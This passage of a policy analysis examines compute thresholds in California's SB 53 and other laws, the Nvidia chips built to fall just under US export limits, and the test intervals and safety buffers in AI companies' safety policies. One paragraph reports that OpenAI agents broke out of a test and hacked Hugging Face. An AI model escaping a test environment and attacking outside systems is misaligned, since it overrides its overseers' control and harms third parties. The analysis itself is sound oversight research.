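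One third is a high threshold. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* estimates that the reasoning training for o1-high, an early OpenAI reasoning model, probably used less than 10% as much compute as the pretraining of GPT-4o. That training greatly improved the model's reasoning, yet an outside company could make a change of the same size to somebody else's model without becoming a provider under the one-third rule.

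Epoch AI concludes more broadly that a single compute total understates what the model can do, because at that scale an operation spent on reasoning training improved a model far more than one spent on pretraining. Reasoning compute was then growing about tenfold every three to five months. That growth can't last long, because reasoning training would soon use most of a developer's training compute, but it could bring such modifications over the one-third mark.

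### How 10^26 got into state law

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report to the government on any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. It set a threshold a thousand times lower, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, where its drafters thought the danger was more specific.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California later adopted its 10^26 threshold. The state's legislature had already used that threshold in SB 1047, a stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. One of his objections was that smaller, more specialised models might be just as dangerous as the ones the bill covered. A year later, he signed SB 53, which is narrower and uses the same threshold.

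SB 53 adds a revenue test. A developer whose model passes 10^26 FLOP has the full set of duties only if it and its affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. Legislators had first set this threshold at $100 million. Developers that meet both tests must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which an analysis for the California State Assembly describes as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Smaller developers whose models pass 10^26 FLOP must publish only a brief transparency report.

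New York's RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026, has the same compute line and revenue test. Illinois has a similar framework, according to the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (2026). The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* lists the law's clear, narrow scope among its strengths but says the definition of a frontier model could be better.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that American bills often use a high compute threshold. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, uses 10^26 FLOP. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act adds a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build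 their own successors. The size of any one training run is a poor guide to that risk.

California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and recommend changes to the legislature. The statute requires it to consider thresholds in federal law and international standards, the views of interested groups, whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them, how simple the rule is, and whether outsiders can check it. These factors are sensible, but none concerns how far the threshold is below the level at which models become dangerous. The stated aim is to keep the definition focused on frontier models, and it could do that even if the frontier moved past that level.

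### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Some of them advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, and some used considerably less than 10^26 FLOP, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). McCandlish gave no figures for individual models. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) relays a later clarification that the count includes post-training, so leaving out reinforcement learning doesn't explain the low numbers.

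McCandlish attributed much of the recent improvement to better algorithms. Outsiders had overestimated Anthropic's training compute, and so had overrated compute as a measure of progress. McCandlish also expected capabilities to improve faster as AI took over more of the research, even if training runs did not get much bigger.

The statement leaves plenty of room for guessing. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, points out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still be above 10^26 FLOP, and thinks that several versions of the mid-sized Opus model are below it. He had earlier put the initial training of the Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10^26. If the new guess is right, the old one was at least three times too high and wrongly placed the models above California's line. *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's speculation that Mythos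 took about 10^27, based on Anthropic's overall supply of compute. That inference now looks shakier, because a company can use many of its chips for experiments or for serving customers.

This weakens a common argument for compute thresholds, that outsiders can check them. Without the company's records, outsiders have to estimate the compute used, and their estimates for Claude were apparently too high. AI companies generally keep these figures secret for competitive reasons, and McCandlish acknowledged that publishing even this much had a downside for Anthropic.

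McCandlish also blamed reliance on the 10^26 line for a gap in the law. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California said the break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told Pho's news outlet that the governor should have signed the earlier one.

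The compute threshold may be only part of the reason SB 53 did not cover the break-in at Hugging Face. The law counts a loss of control over a model as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt. A model deceiving its developer can also count, but only under separate conditions. Even a threshold of 10^25 FLOP might not have covered the break-in if the definition of an incident stayed the same.

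### Anthropic's proposal and the cost to smaller firms

When Anthropic supported SB 53, it called the 10^26 FLOP threshold a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish thinks the lower threshold would affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently and so has more models between the two thresholds. If so, the proposal puts Anthropic at a disadvantage, which is a reason to take it seriously. McCandlish also admitted that the company can't see its competitors' figures.

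David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, objected to a proposed 10^25 FLOP threshold on 30 November. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), Sacks said that 10^25 is about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOP of leading models. A threshold that low would cover small companies and independent developers whose models are much weaker. Compliance has fixed costs, which rich laboratories can absorb more easily, so the rules could help the companies they were meant to restrain.

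The factor of a hundred is right for a model trained with 10^27 FLOP, but for most of the 2026 Claude models the factor is less than ten. McCandlish's statement, made four days after Sacks spoke, suggests that some quite capable models are not far above the proposed line.

The point about small firms is stronger, because a run of 10^25 FLOP is no longer very expensive. An Nvidia H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak. At 40% utilisation, the run takes about 7 million chip-hours, which would cost about $14 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. A well-funded start-up can pay that but may not have a team of lawyers and safety testers.

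A company-size test answers most of this objection. Anthropic's proposal covers only large developers, and under California's $500 million revenue test, a start-up above the compute line would have only the lighter duties. The EU has no such test for its systemic-risk class, so Sacks's argument is stronger there.

But the revenue test can exempt dangerous models, because a small firm's model can be as dangerous as a large firm's, and small firms catch up quickly once a leader has shown the way. The findings in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledge that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and require further legislation. The revenue test is a reasonable way to spare small firms while the most dangerous models all come from large ones, but it will be much harder to defend if that changes.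 California's government already seems to be moving away from exempting small firms. The Governor of California's November announcement, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), recommends baseline standards that all AI companies would have to follow.

### How many models will pass each line

A fixed line covers more models every year as training runs grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) uses Epoch AI's data to report that about 30 publicly available models were above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025, and two were above 10^26. It also forecasts the number of models above each line by the end of 2028.

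They started with the total compute used for AI. They combined two annual growth rates, 3.4-fold and 6.3-fold, giving the lower one three times as much weight, which comes to about 4.1-fold. They assumed that 40% of the total would go into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divided this training compute among models of different sizes according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, about 90% of training compute went into models within a factor of ten of the largest.

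| Line | April 2025 | End of 2028, median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | about 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

Kumar and Manning warn that the number of regulated models may differ from these figures. The European total could be lower because some developers will never offer their models in Europe and the Act may not cover image and video generators. It could be higher because their data cover only notable models and exclude those that other companies have modified. The Anthropic disclosure is another reason to expect fewer models, at least above 10^26 FLOP. The forecast assumes that each year's largest run accounts for 5% to 50% of the compute used to train released models. If developers get their improvements from algorithms and use the chips for something else, fewer runs will exceed the threshold.

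If the forecast is right, a regulator's workload at 10^25 FLOP will grow more than fivefold in under four years, and many of the additional models will be well behind the frontier by then, which is a reason to raise the threshold. But better methods also let a model below the threshold do more each year, which is a reason to lower it. Both arguments are correct, and moving a single number can't satisfy both. The Commission may revise its threshold in either direction, and pressure from companies will probably push it upwards.

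One alternative is a threshold that moves with the frontier. Kumar and Manning consider setting it at a tenth of the largest training run so far, and find that it would cover 14 to 16 new models a year, a number that would hardly grow. This would suit an agency with a fixed staff, but the margin would shrink faster. If the largest run grows fourfold a year, so does the threshold, and if the danger point also falls threefold a year, the margin shrinks by a factor of 12 each year, instead of 3 with a fixed threshold.

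### The case against using compute at all

Experts are split on compute thresholds. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports responses to 98 statements from 166 of the 379 specialists invited from government, business, universities and civil society. Supporters of compute thresholds said they are easy to measure and that outsiders can verify them. Critics said developers can game them and that they quickly stop working. Both camps widely agreed that nobody should use training compute alone to decide whether a system's risk is unacceptable.

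The survey ran in September and October 2024, just as the first reasoning models appeared, so the critics had less evidence than they would have now. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that it was also biased, because asking people what a threshold should look like suggests that there should be one. Still, the point of agreement has held up well.

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in 2024. She argued that the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that scaling laws don't predict which abilities a larger model will have. On this view, setting a threshold above every existing model is a bet, without much evidence, that danger will arrive at that size. Hooker suggested that governments that keep compute thresholds should adjust them as the field changes and combine them with other measures of risk.

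One of Hooker's examples is that Llama 3 8B, a 2024 model with 8 billion parameters, outperformed Falcon 180B, a 2023 model with 180 billion. The difference in size overstates the problem for a compute threshold, because Llama's developer trained the smaller model on more data, about 15 trillion tokens against Falcon's 3.5 trillion. By the formula 6 × N × D, the two runs took about 7 × 10^23 and 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The newer model was over 20 times smaller but used about a fifth as much compute, which is still a large drop within about a year.

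The usual reply, made by Heim and Koessler, is that a compute threshold is only a first filter. This answers the half of Hooker's case about harmless models, because a first filter can acceptably catch some of them. But if the filter misses a dangerous model, nobody is required to examine that model more closely. Most of the newer evidence, including the Anthropic disclosure, concerns such misses.

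The reply therefore works better in Europe than in California. The Commission can designate a model below its threshold if the model is capable enough. California's definition of a frontier model has no such exception, so it excludes a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, however capable. Adding a power to designate models would probably improve SB 53 more than a more exact threshold would.

### The margin of each line, then and now

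The largest model of 2023 was Google's Gemini Ultra, trained with about 5 × 10^25 FLOP according to the data that Kumar and Manning use. If it was harmless, the danger point at the time was higher than that, and the European line of 10^25, agreed in December 2023, started with a safety margin of at least a factor of 5. The same reasoning does not guarantee any margin for the American line of 10^26, which was twice the compute of the largest known training run.

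If efficiency triples each year, the European guarantee's factor of 5 runs out in about a year and a half, before the duties for these models took effect in August 2025. If efficiency grows tenfold each year, it lasts a little over eight months. The table shows how much compute a developer would have needed in late 2023 to match a model trained at each line three years later.

| Gain per year | A run of 10^25 in late 2026 equals | A run of 10^26 in late 2026 equals |
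|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^26 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^26 | 2.7 × 10^27 |
| 10 | 10^28 | 10^29 |

Even at the lowest rate, a threefold gain each year, a developer can now stay below the European line and train a model stronger than the best of 2023. Such a model isn't necessarily dangerous, and the line still has some margin if the true danger point was far above Gemini Ultra. But even at that rate, the 10^25 line has a margin above 1 today only if the dangerous capability required more than 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP with the methods of 2023. For the 10^26 line, it must have required more than 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP.

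Choosing a newer harmless model as the baseline doesn't restore the guarantee. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, used about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. If training efficiency improves threefold a year, a developer could match it at the end of 2026 with about 2 × 10^24 FLOP. If it improves tenfold a year, about 10^23 would be enough. A limit with a guaranteed margin would have to be lower still, and no legislature has proposed one.

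The disclosure about Claude allows a more direct comparison. In 2025 several developers could no longer rule out that their newest models had crossed a capability threshold. By 2026 Anthropic was advancing the frontier with models trained on less than 10^26 FLOP. The California and New York line may therefore already have a margin below 1 for some harms, and there is no good evidence that its margin is above 1. The European line is in a somewhat better position. Anthropic expects a line at 10^25 to cover more of its models, so at least some of them must lie between the two lines. If those models are at the danger point, the European line has a margin of less than 10, which a tenfold yearly gain would eliminate within a year.

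## Chips designed to fall just under a limit

A company that knows the exact figure in a rule can design a product to fall below it. The best-documented case in AI began in October 2022, when the US government restricted sales of powerful AI chips to China. A month later, according to Reuters' *Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets US export controls* (2022), Chinese sellers were advertising a new Nvidia chip that was nearly identical to a restricted one but was not covered by the restriction.

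### Two measures joined by "and"

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, wanted to limit China's ability to train AI for military use. Its October 2022 rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, required exporters to get a licence to send a chip to China if the chip reached both of two thresholds, and BIS would normally refuse.

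One value was a processing performance of 4,800. Processing performance is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers scores 4,800, and so does one that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. The other was a link speed of 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s), counting data both sent to and received from other chips.

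Nvidia's A100, the data-centre chip from the earlier examples, performs up to 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 312 × 16 = 4,992. Its link speed is exactly 600 GB/s. BIS seems to have based both limits on this chip.

Link speed matters because developers split the training of a large model across thousands of chips, which keep sending each other partial results. A chip with slow links spends more of its time waiting. Because the rule covered only chips that reached both the processing-speed and link-speed thresholds, it also spared gaming chips, which can be fast but have slow links. But a designer could escape the rule by lowering only one of the two speeds, and would naturally pick the one customers would miss least.

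### The A800 and the H800

To replace the A100 in China, Nvidia made the A800, which has a slower link that exchanges data at 400 GB/s, according to AI Business' *Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban*. The other main specifications stayed the same or nearly so, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports*. The US export rule also covered chips that could be programmed to reach 600 GB/s, which is presumably why an Nvidia spokesperson said, in a statement relayed by HotHardware, that the A800 "cannot be programmed to exceed" the threshold. Nvidia then sold a version of the newer H100 with slower links as the H800.

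| Chip | Processing performance | Link speed (GB/s) | Licence needed for China, 2022 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | no |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | no |

The H800 had more than three times the processing performance named in the rule, but Nvidia could still sell it freely. Tom's Hardware's *US Prohibits Exports of Nvidia's A800 and H800 to China* notes that Intel did something similar with its Gaudi 2 chip.

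How much a slower link slows training depends on how long the chips spend waiting for data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a training run on A100s takes 100 days, 80 computing and 20 waiting. On A800s the waiting takes 600/400 = 1.5 times as long, so the run takes 80 + 20 × 1.5 = 110 days. If a run on H100s has the same split, the waiting takes 900/400 = 2.25 times as long on H800s, and the run takes 125 days. Engineers can reduce the delay by having the chips compute while data is in transit. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that it pretrained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in less than two months.

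In its revised rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS said that chips below the 2022 line could provide "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. The A800 had a margin of 600/400 = 1.5 in link speed but almost none in usefulness for training, which was what BIS cared about.

### The October 2023 revision

In October 2023, BIS stopped using link speed as a criterion and required a licence for any data-centre chip with a processing performance of 4,800 or more, which covered both the A800 and the H800.

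BIS also anticipated another workaround. A Chinese company could buy more chips, each a little below 4,800, and end up with the same total. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that lowering the limit to 1,600 would have dealt with this but would also have caught discontinued data-centre chips and consumer gaming chips, which the government did not want to control. So BIS added a measure called performance density:

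performance density = processing performance / chip area in square millimetres

Newer manufacturing methods fit more operations into the same area, so density separates modern chips from old ones. BIS used it to sort data-centre chips into three groups:

| What the exporter needs for China | Processing performance | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | 4,800 or more | any |
| Licence | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
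| Notification | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| Notification | 1,600 to 4,800 | 3.2 to 5.92 |
| Neither | all other combinations | all other combinations |

The 2022 rule also had two measures, but a chip needed a licence only if it reached both. Under the 2023 rule, a modern chip can need a licence because of its total performance or its density, so lowering one may not be enough. A chip with a total performance of 4,700 must have an area of at least 4,700 / 5.92 ≈ 794 square millimetres to avoid needing a licence. That is close to the largest single chip manufacturers can print, and the exporter would still have to notify BIS. Dividing the design into several small chips doesn't help if they share a circuit board, because BIS counts the whole board.

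### The notification band as a margin

An exporter with a chip in the notification band must tell the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) before the first shipment to China. BIS and other agencies then have 25 days to decide whether to object. In its announcement, BIS described these chips as "just below the restricted threshold".

The band works as a safety margin. If 4,800 is the danger point, a chip at the band's lower edge of 2,400 is below it by a factor of 2. A harmless chip inside the band may be delayed by only 25 days, whereas a lower licence threshold would probably have kept it out of China altogether. If a company designs a chip to score 4,799, BIS learns of it before any reach China. The lower thresholds in the treaty proposals compared earlier serve a similar purpose, though they are set at about a hundredth of the ban level instead of half.

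Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, has a score of 2,368, which is 1.3% below the start of the band, based on its published speed of 148 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Its density of about 2.9 is also below the 3.2 that would have required notification at that performance. Nvidia had again designed a chip to fall just under a limit, but the band had put that limit at a safer level. To stay under it, Nvidia had to give up about 85% of the H100's processing performance, whereas it had given up none with the H800.

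The H20 matched or beat the H100 on two features that the rule left out. It had the same link speed, 900 GB/s, and its memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip reads data from its own memory, was about 4,000 GB/s, against 3,350 for the H100. Fast memory helps most when people use a finished model, because the chip repeatedly rereads the model's parameters to generate an answer. The US government halted H20 sales to China in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, according to Becher in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

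### Lawful design or a flaw in the rule

Nvidia did nothing illegal when it designed the A800. By publishing two numbers, BIS told companies what they could sell. It also said it had tried not to interfere unduly with commercial trade, so chips below the line were supposed to remain on sale. CSET writes that Nvidia "legally developed" its chips for China, and HotHardware's writer chose "sidestepped" over "evaded". On this reading, the government should have written a different rule if it wanted to stop the A800.

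The other reading is that a sharp limit on one measure encourages companies to design around it. The A800 is good evidence for this, because Nvidia mainly changed the specification that BIS had limited. Nvidia also had the new chip on sale in a month, while BIS took a year to revise the rule.

The two readings are compatible because one is about Nvidia's conduct and the other is about the rule. The second is more useful for setting a margin because it applies even if nobody behaves badly or misjudges a danger. A regulator should expect companies to find the cheapest legal design and should ask how dangerous that design would be. For example, in 2022 BIS could have asked what a chip with an A100's processor and slightly slower links could do.

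### What the remedies cost in certainty

Each way of making a limit harder to design around also makes it harder for an honest company to know whether it complies. Adding measures, for example, means more calculations in which a company can make mistakes. One company told BIS that only a small group of experts could fully understand the 2022 rule, and that others would restrict legitimate trade out of caution. Another pointed out that the industry had no consistent definition of an "operation", which the processing measure depended on. BIS accepted that the calculation was ambiguous and rewrote it. Even BIS made a mistake in the 2023 document, telling commenters that it had kept the link-speed measure, which the new limits leave out.

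A test that relies on judgment is harder to design around than a numerical limit. Under the 2023 rule, chips that are not "designed or marketed" for data centres never need an ordinary licence, and need notification only at 4,800 or above. CSET explains that officials and lawyers look at a chip's features as well as its advertising, so a company can't avoid the stricter rules by calling a data-centre chip a gaming chip. But lawyers may disagree about how to classify the same chip.

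An unpublished test does the most to deter companies from designing chips just under a limit, because nobody can design to a number they don't know. The notification band is partly such a test, since CSET says the standard BIS uses to review chips in the band is unknown. But a company could spend years on a chip before learning whether it is allowed to sell it, and a cautious company might drop a harmless product. The test may also become less secret over time, since a company that submits several chips will learn roughly what the limit is.

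Published limits give less certainty than they seem to, however. BIS had scheduled the 2023 rule to take effect on 17 November, but on 23 October officials told Nvidia that it applied immediately to several of its chips, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023). The H20 met every published limit, but Nvidia still lost three months of H20 sales. BIS has defended short notice by arguing that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese companies stockpile equipment and parts.

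A published line with a band below it seems the best compromise. Companies whose products fall below the band know they can sell them, and only products within it need a case-by-case decision.

### The rules in late 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review of license applications for chips with a processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. It gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. By AMD's published figures, the MI325X has a processing performance of about 20,900, so BIS appears to have chosen the performance limit to fit that chip.

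The conditions leave little room for designing a new chip to fall just under the limit. The chip must already have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, and an independent American laboratory must test samples before export. Shipments to China also can't exceed half the number shipped to American customers, so a chip made only for China would have a quota of zero. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that a US official told Congress in July that very few H200s had reached China.

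Chinese companies could also avoid the chip limits by renting computing power abroad, a gap that CSET pointed out in 2023. In November 2026 BIS began requiring licences for data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exporters now also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the Commerce Secretary considers these countries more likely than most to pass chips on.

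### Would anyone notice the same thing with training compute?

The chip case doesn't show that AI developers hold their training runs just below legal thresholds. Nvidia had a strong reason to design around the export rule, which it said could cost it hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. A developer who crosses 10^25 FLOP in Europe has to test and report but can still sell the model, so it has much less reason to stay just below the threshold than it would if the law banned models above it.

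Crowding just below a training compute threshold would be harder to see than crowding below a chip limit. A chip's specifications are public, and under the 2022 rule BIS took its figures from the manufacturer's brochure, but training compute is usually secret. To detect crowding below the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a researcher could compare the number of training runs between 5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP with the number between 10^25 and 2 × 10^25, and look for a surplus in the lower group. Each group spans only a factor of 2, but outside estimates can be wrong by a factor of 3, as one estimate for Claude apparently was. Errors that large would spread a cluster of runs at 9 × 10^24 FLOP across both groups and beyond them.

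Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models fell below 10^26 FLOP is weak evidence of crowding just under that threshold, because it included no figures for individual models. Anthropic has also asked for a lower threshold, which a company trying to stay under the current one would be unlikely to do.

Regulators could get better data by copying the notification band. Developers don't currently have to notify the European Commission of a training run planned for 9 × 10^24 FLOP. If they had to report the compute of every run above, say, 3 × 10^24 FLOP, with no other duties, the Commission could see whether runs were clustering just below the threshold. These reports would not reveal every kind of gaming, since a developer can also make a model more capable without using more compute, or aim at some other measure, such as pretraining loss.

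## The buffers in AI companies' safety policies

AI companies began setting limits for their own models in 2023. These limits are capability thresholds, so a company can learn how close a model is to one only by testing it, and thorough tests take weeks. The companies planned to test at intervals and to keep a safety margin, which they called a buffer, that would last until the next test. At first they gave numbers for the intervals, and Anthropic also gave one for the buffer. By 2026 the companies had dropped nearly all of these numbers.

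### How the interval and the buffer are linked

If a company tests a model partway through training and finds it below a threshold, the model may pass the threshold before the next test. Users may also get more out of the finished model than the testers did, for example by connecting it to better tools or training it further on a narrow task. Researchers use the term "elicitation" for drawing out a model's abilities.

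If the company tests again whenever effective compute has grown by a factor r, and later elicitation is worth a further factor u, then the threshold must lie above the tested model by a factor of at least

B = r × u

If r is 4 and u is 1.5, the company needs a buffer of 6. With a smaller buffer, it can pass every test on schedule and still have a model over the threshold.

The time a test takes also uses up some of the buffer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) set a goal of finishing testing and reaching a decision within about a month of the trigger. If a training run lasts 100 days at a steady pace and the trigger comes on day 25, the decision arrives on about day 55, when the model has had 55/25 = 2.2 times as much training as the version tested. As a partial remedy, the executive in charge of the policy could allow less than the usual fourfold growth before the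 next test if a model came out just below a threshold.

### The numbers in the first policies

Anthropic published the first of these policies in September 2023, promising to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements made after pretraining. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records that the 2023 method also included a sixfold buffer and testers were to use 1% of compute for elicitation.

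If the sixfold buffer is read as a multiple of effective compute, like the fourfold interval, it leaves a factor of 6/4 = 1.5 for everything except further training. Whether that was enough depends on how fast post-training methods improve. If they improve threefold a year, they improve by a factor of about 1.3 in three months, and the total of 4 × 1.3 ≈ 5.3 is within the buffer. If they improve tenfold a year, the three-month factor is 1.8, and the total of 7.1 exceeds the buffer.

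OpenAI followed with a beta version of its Preparedness Framework, dated 18 December 2023 in the AGORA database of AI policies (*OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*). OpenAI planned to test again at every doubling of effective compute. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, released in May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. It gave no number for its buffer, but said its tests would give warning if a model might reach a threshold before the next round.

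The interval between tests shows how cautious a policy is only when the buffer is also known. OpenAI's interval is the shortest of the three and Google DeepMind's the longest, but a company that tests at every sixfold increase and keeps a thirtyfold buffer is safer than one that tests at every doubling and lets models come within a factor of 2 of the threshold. Only Anthropic published both numbers, so only its policy let outsiders compare the buffer with the interval.

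### What users can draw out later

The best-known estimate of u comes from *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), by Tom Davidson, Jean-Stanislas Denain and colleagues. They reviewed published techniques for improving a finished model, such as better prompts, tools like a web browser, programs that let the model work through a task in steps, and methods for choosing the best of several answers. To compare the techniques, they estimated how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement, which they called the compute-equivalent gain. Most of the techniques were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than a twentyfold increase. Their cost was low, as Heim and Koessler also reported.

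| First policy | Test interval (effective compute) | Buffer needed if u = 5 | Buffer needed if u = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | 2 | 10 | 40 |
| Anthropic, 2023 | 4 | 20 | 80 |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | 6 | 30 | 120 |

These buffers are probably too large for a careful company. Testers can use most of the known techniques themselves, and 1% of compute is enough for a typical one, so u should cover only techniques they missed or that nobody had yet invented. Davidson and colleagues also relied on papers that reported successes rather than running their own experiments, and a technique that helps a lot with mathematics may not help at all with laboratory work.

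But an important technique, reasoning training, did appear in late 2024, and Epoch AI estimated its gain at roughly tenfold. A company that had cleared a model shortly before, with a sixfold buffer and a fourfold interval between evaluations, would have left a factor of only 1.5 for that gain.

Companies have since acknowledged the gap but have not quantified it. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic said it included headroom in case someone fine-tuned or stole a model in the months after testing, but called the effect very difficult to estimate. It cleared a model only if it was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances" in widely accessible techniques. Reasoning training was arguably such an advance, so this wording excludes the kind of advance for which a buffer matters most.

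OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) describes testing a version of the model that almost never refuses, at its most capable settings and with the best tools available. OpenAI treats even that result as a lower bound on what users may achieve. This interpretation is right, but it only helps if someone then estimates how far above the lower bound users might get.

### What replaced the numbers

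Anthropic removed the sixfold buffer in October 2024. It kept the fourfold interval but doubled the calendar interval to six months, because testing every three months had taken time its teams could have spent improving the tests. If post-training methods improve threefold a year, they improve by a factor of 1.73 in six months. The combined increase is then 4 × 1.73 ≈ 6.9, so the old buffer would no longer have been enough.

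Anthropic says it dropped the buffer because specific methods go out of date and because the science of evaluations wasn't mature enough to predict precisely how large the buffer should be. Anthropic replaced the numerical buffer with informal estimates of how much a model would improve before the next round of evaluations.

The second reason is a good argument against trusting the figure of 6, but it doesn't do much to justify having no figure. The Air Corps didn't calculate its factor of 1.5 either, but the factor gave designers a standard that anyone could check. A company that is unsure how large its buffer should be can choose a larger one. An informal estimate may well be more accurate than a fixed multiple, but outsiders can't tell when a buffer set that way has shrunk.

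Version 2.2 still had another kind of buffer, which didn't depend on compute. For the thresholds on automated AI research, Anthropic used an easier checkpoint, the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Anthropic considered any model that couldn't do this to be below the research thresholds. Reaching the checkpoint triggered fuller tests and a push for better security.

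Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, completely rewrote the policy and dropped the fourfold interval and the research checkpoint. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, arguing that the remaining risk is acceptable. It said it couldn't yet specify in advance which tests would show that a model had passed a threshold. It also stopped promising to meet its full recommendations alone, because if one company pauses while others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace. Anthropic admits that this flexibility is a problem because developers may disagree about what counts as a good argument for safety.

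Version 3.4, from July 2026, keeps the three-to-six-month schedule and adds deadlines for separate analyses. Anthropic must publish one when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, and within 30 days of finding that a model used only internally poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

When reports follow a calendar schedule, effective compute grows more between them if progress speeds up. In Anthropic's own example, effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, and 81-fold if progress doubles its pace. At the normal rate, it grows by a factor of 1.7 to 3 between Risk Reports, which is less than the factor of 4 that the old interval allowed. At the faster rate, it grows by a factor of 3 to 9. The extra analyses should cover some of that growth, but they depend on someone at Anthropic judging that a model is significantly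 more capable or more dangerous.

Anthropic also rewrote two of the thresholds between versions 3.0 and 3.4. In February it defined the research threshold as a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. By July the threshold required either models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or a doubling in the pace of AI progress that plausibly came largely from automation and seemed likely to accelerate further. Anthropic explains that the threshold would not be crossed if AI made research dramatically faster but other factors slowed it by as much. A company can observe a doubled pace only after the acceleration has begun, so this part of the test gives little early warning unless staff forecast the doubling. Anthropic says it may be sensible to add earlier and more easily measured thresholds, which is what the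 old checkpoint was.

Anthropic first set its higher biology threshold at significant help for capable teams seeking weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. In May 2026, it lowered the threshold by extending it to weapons about as destructive as COVID-19, but also raised it by requiring that the model be able to stand in for one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. Nobody outside the company can work out whether the margin grew, because there is no common scale for comparing the two changes.

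OpenAI no longer has a compute interval either. Its 2025 framework requires automated tests before release for every model or update with a plausible chance of reaching a new threshold. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score set in advance as a sign that the model may have reached the level of concern. A group of senior staff then weighs all the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides.

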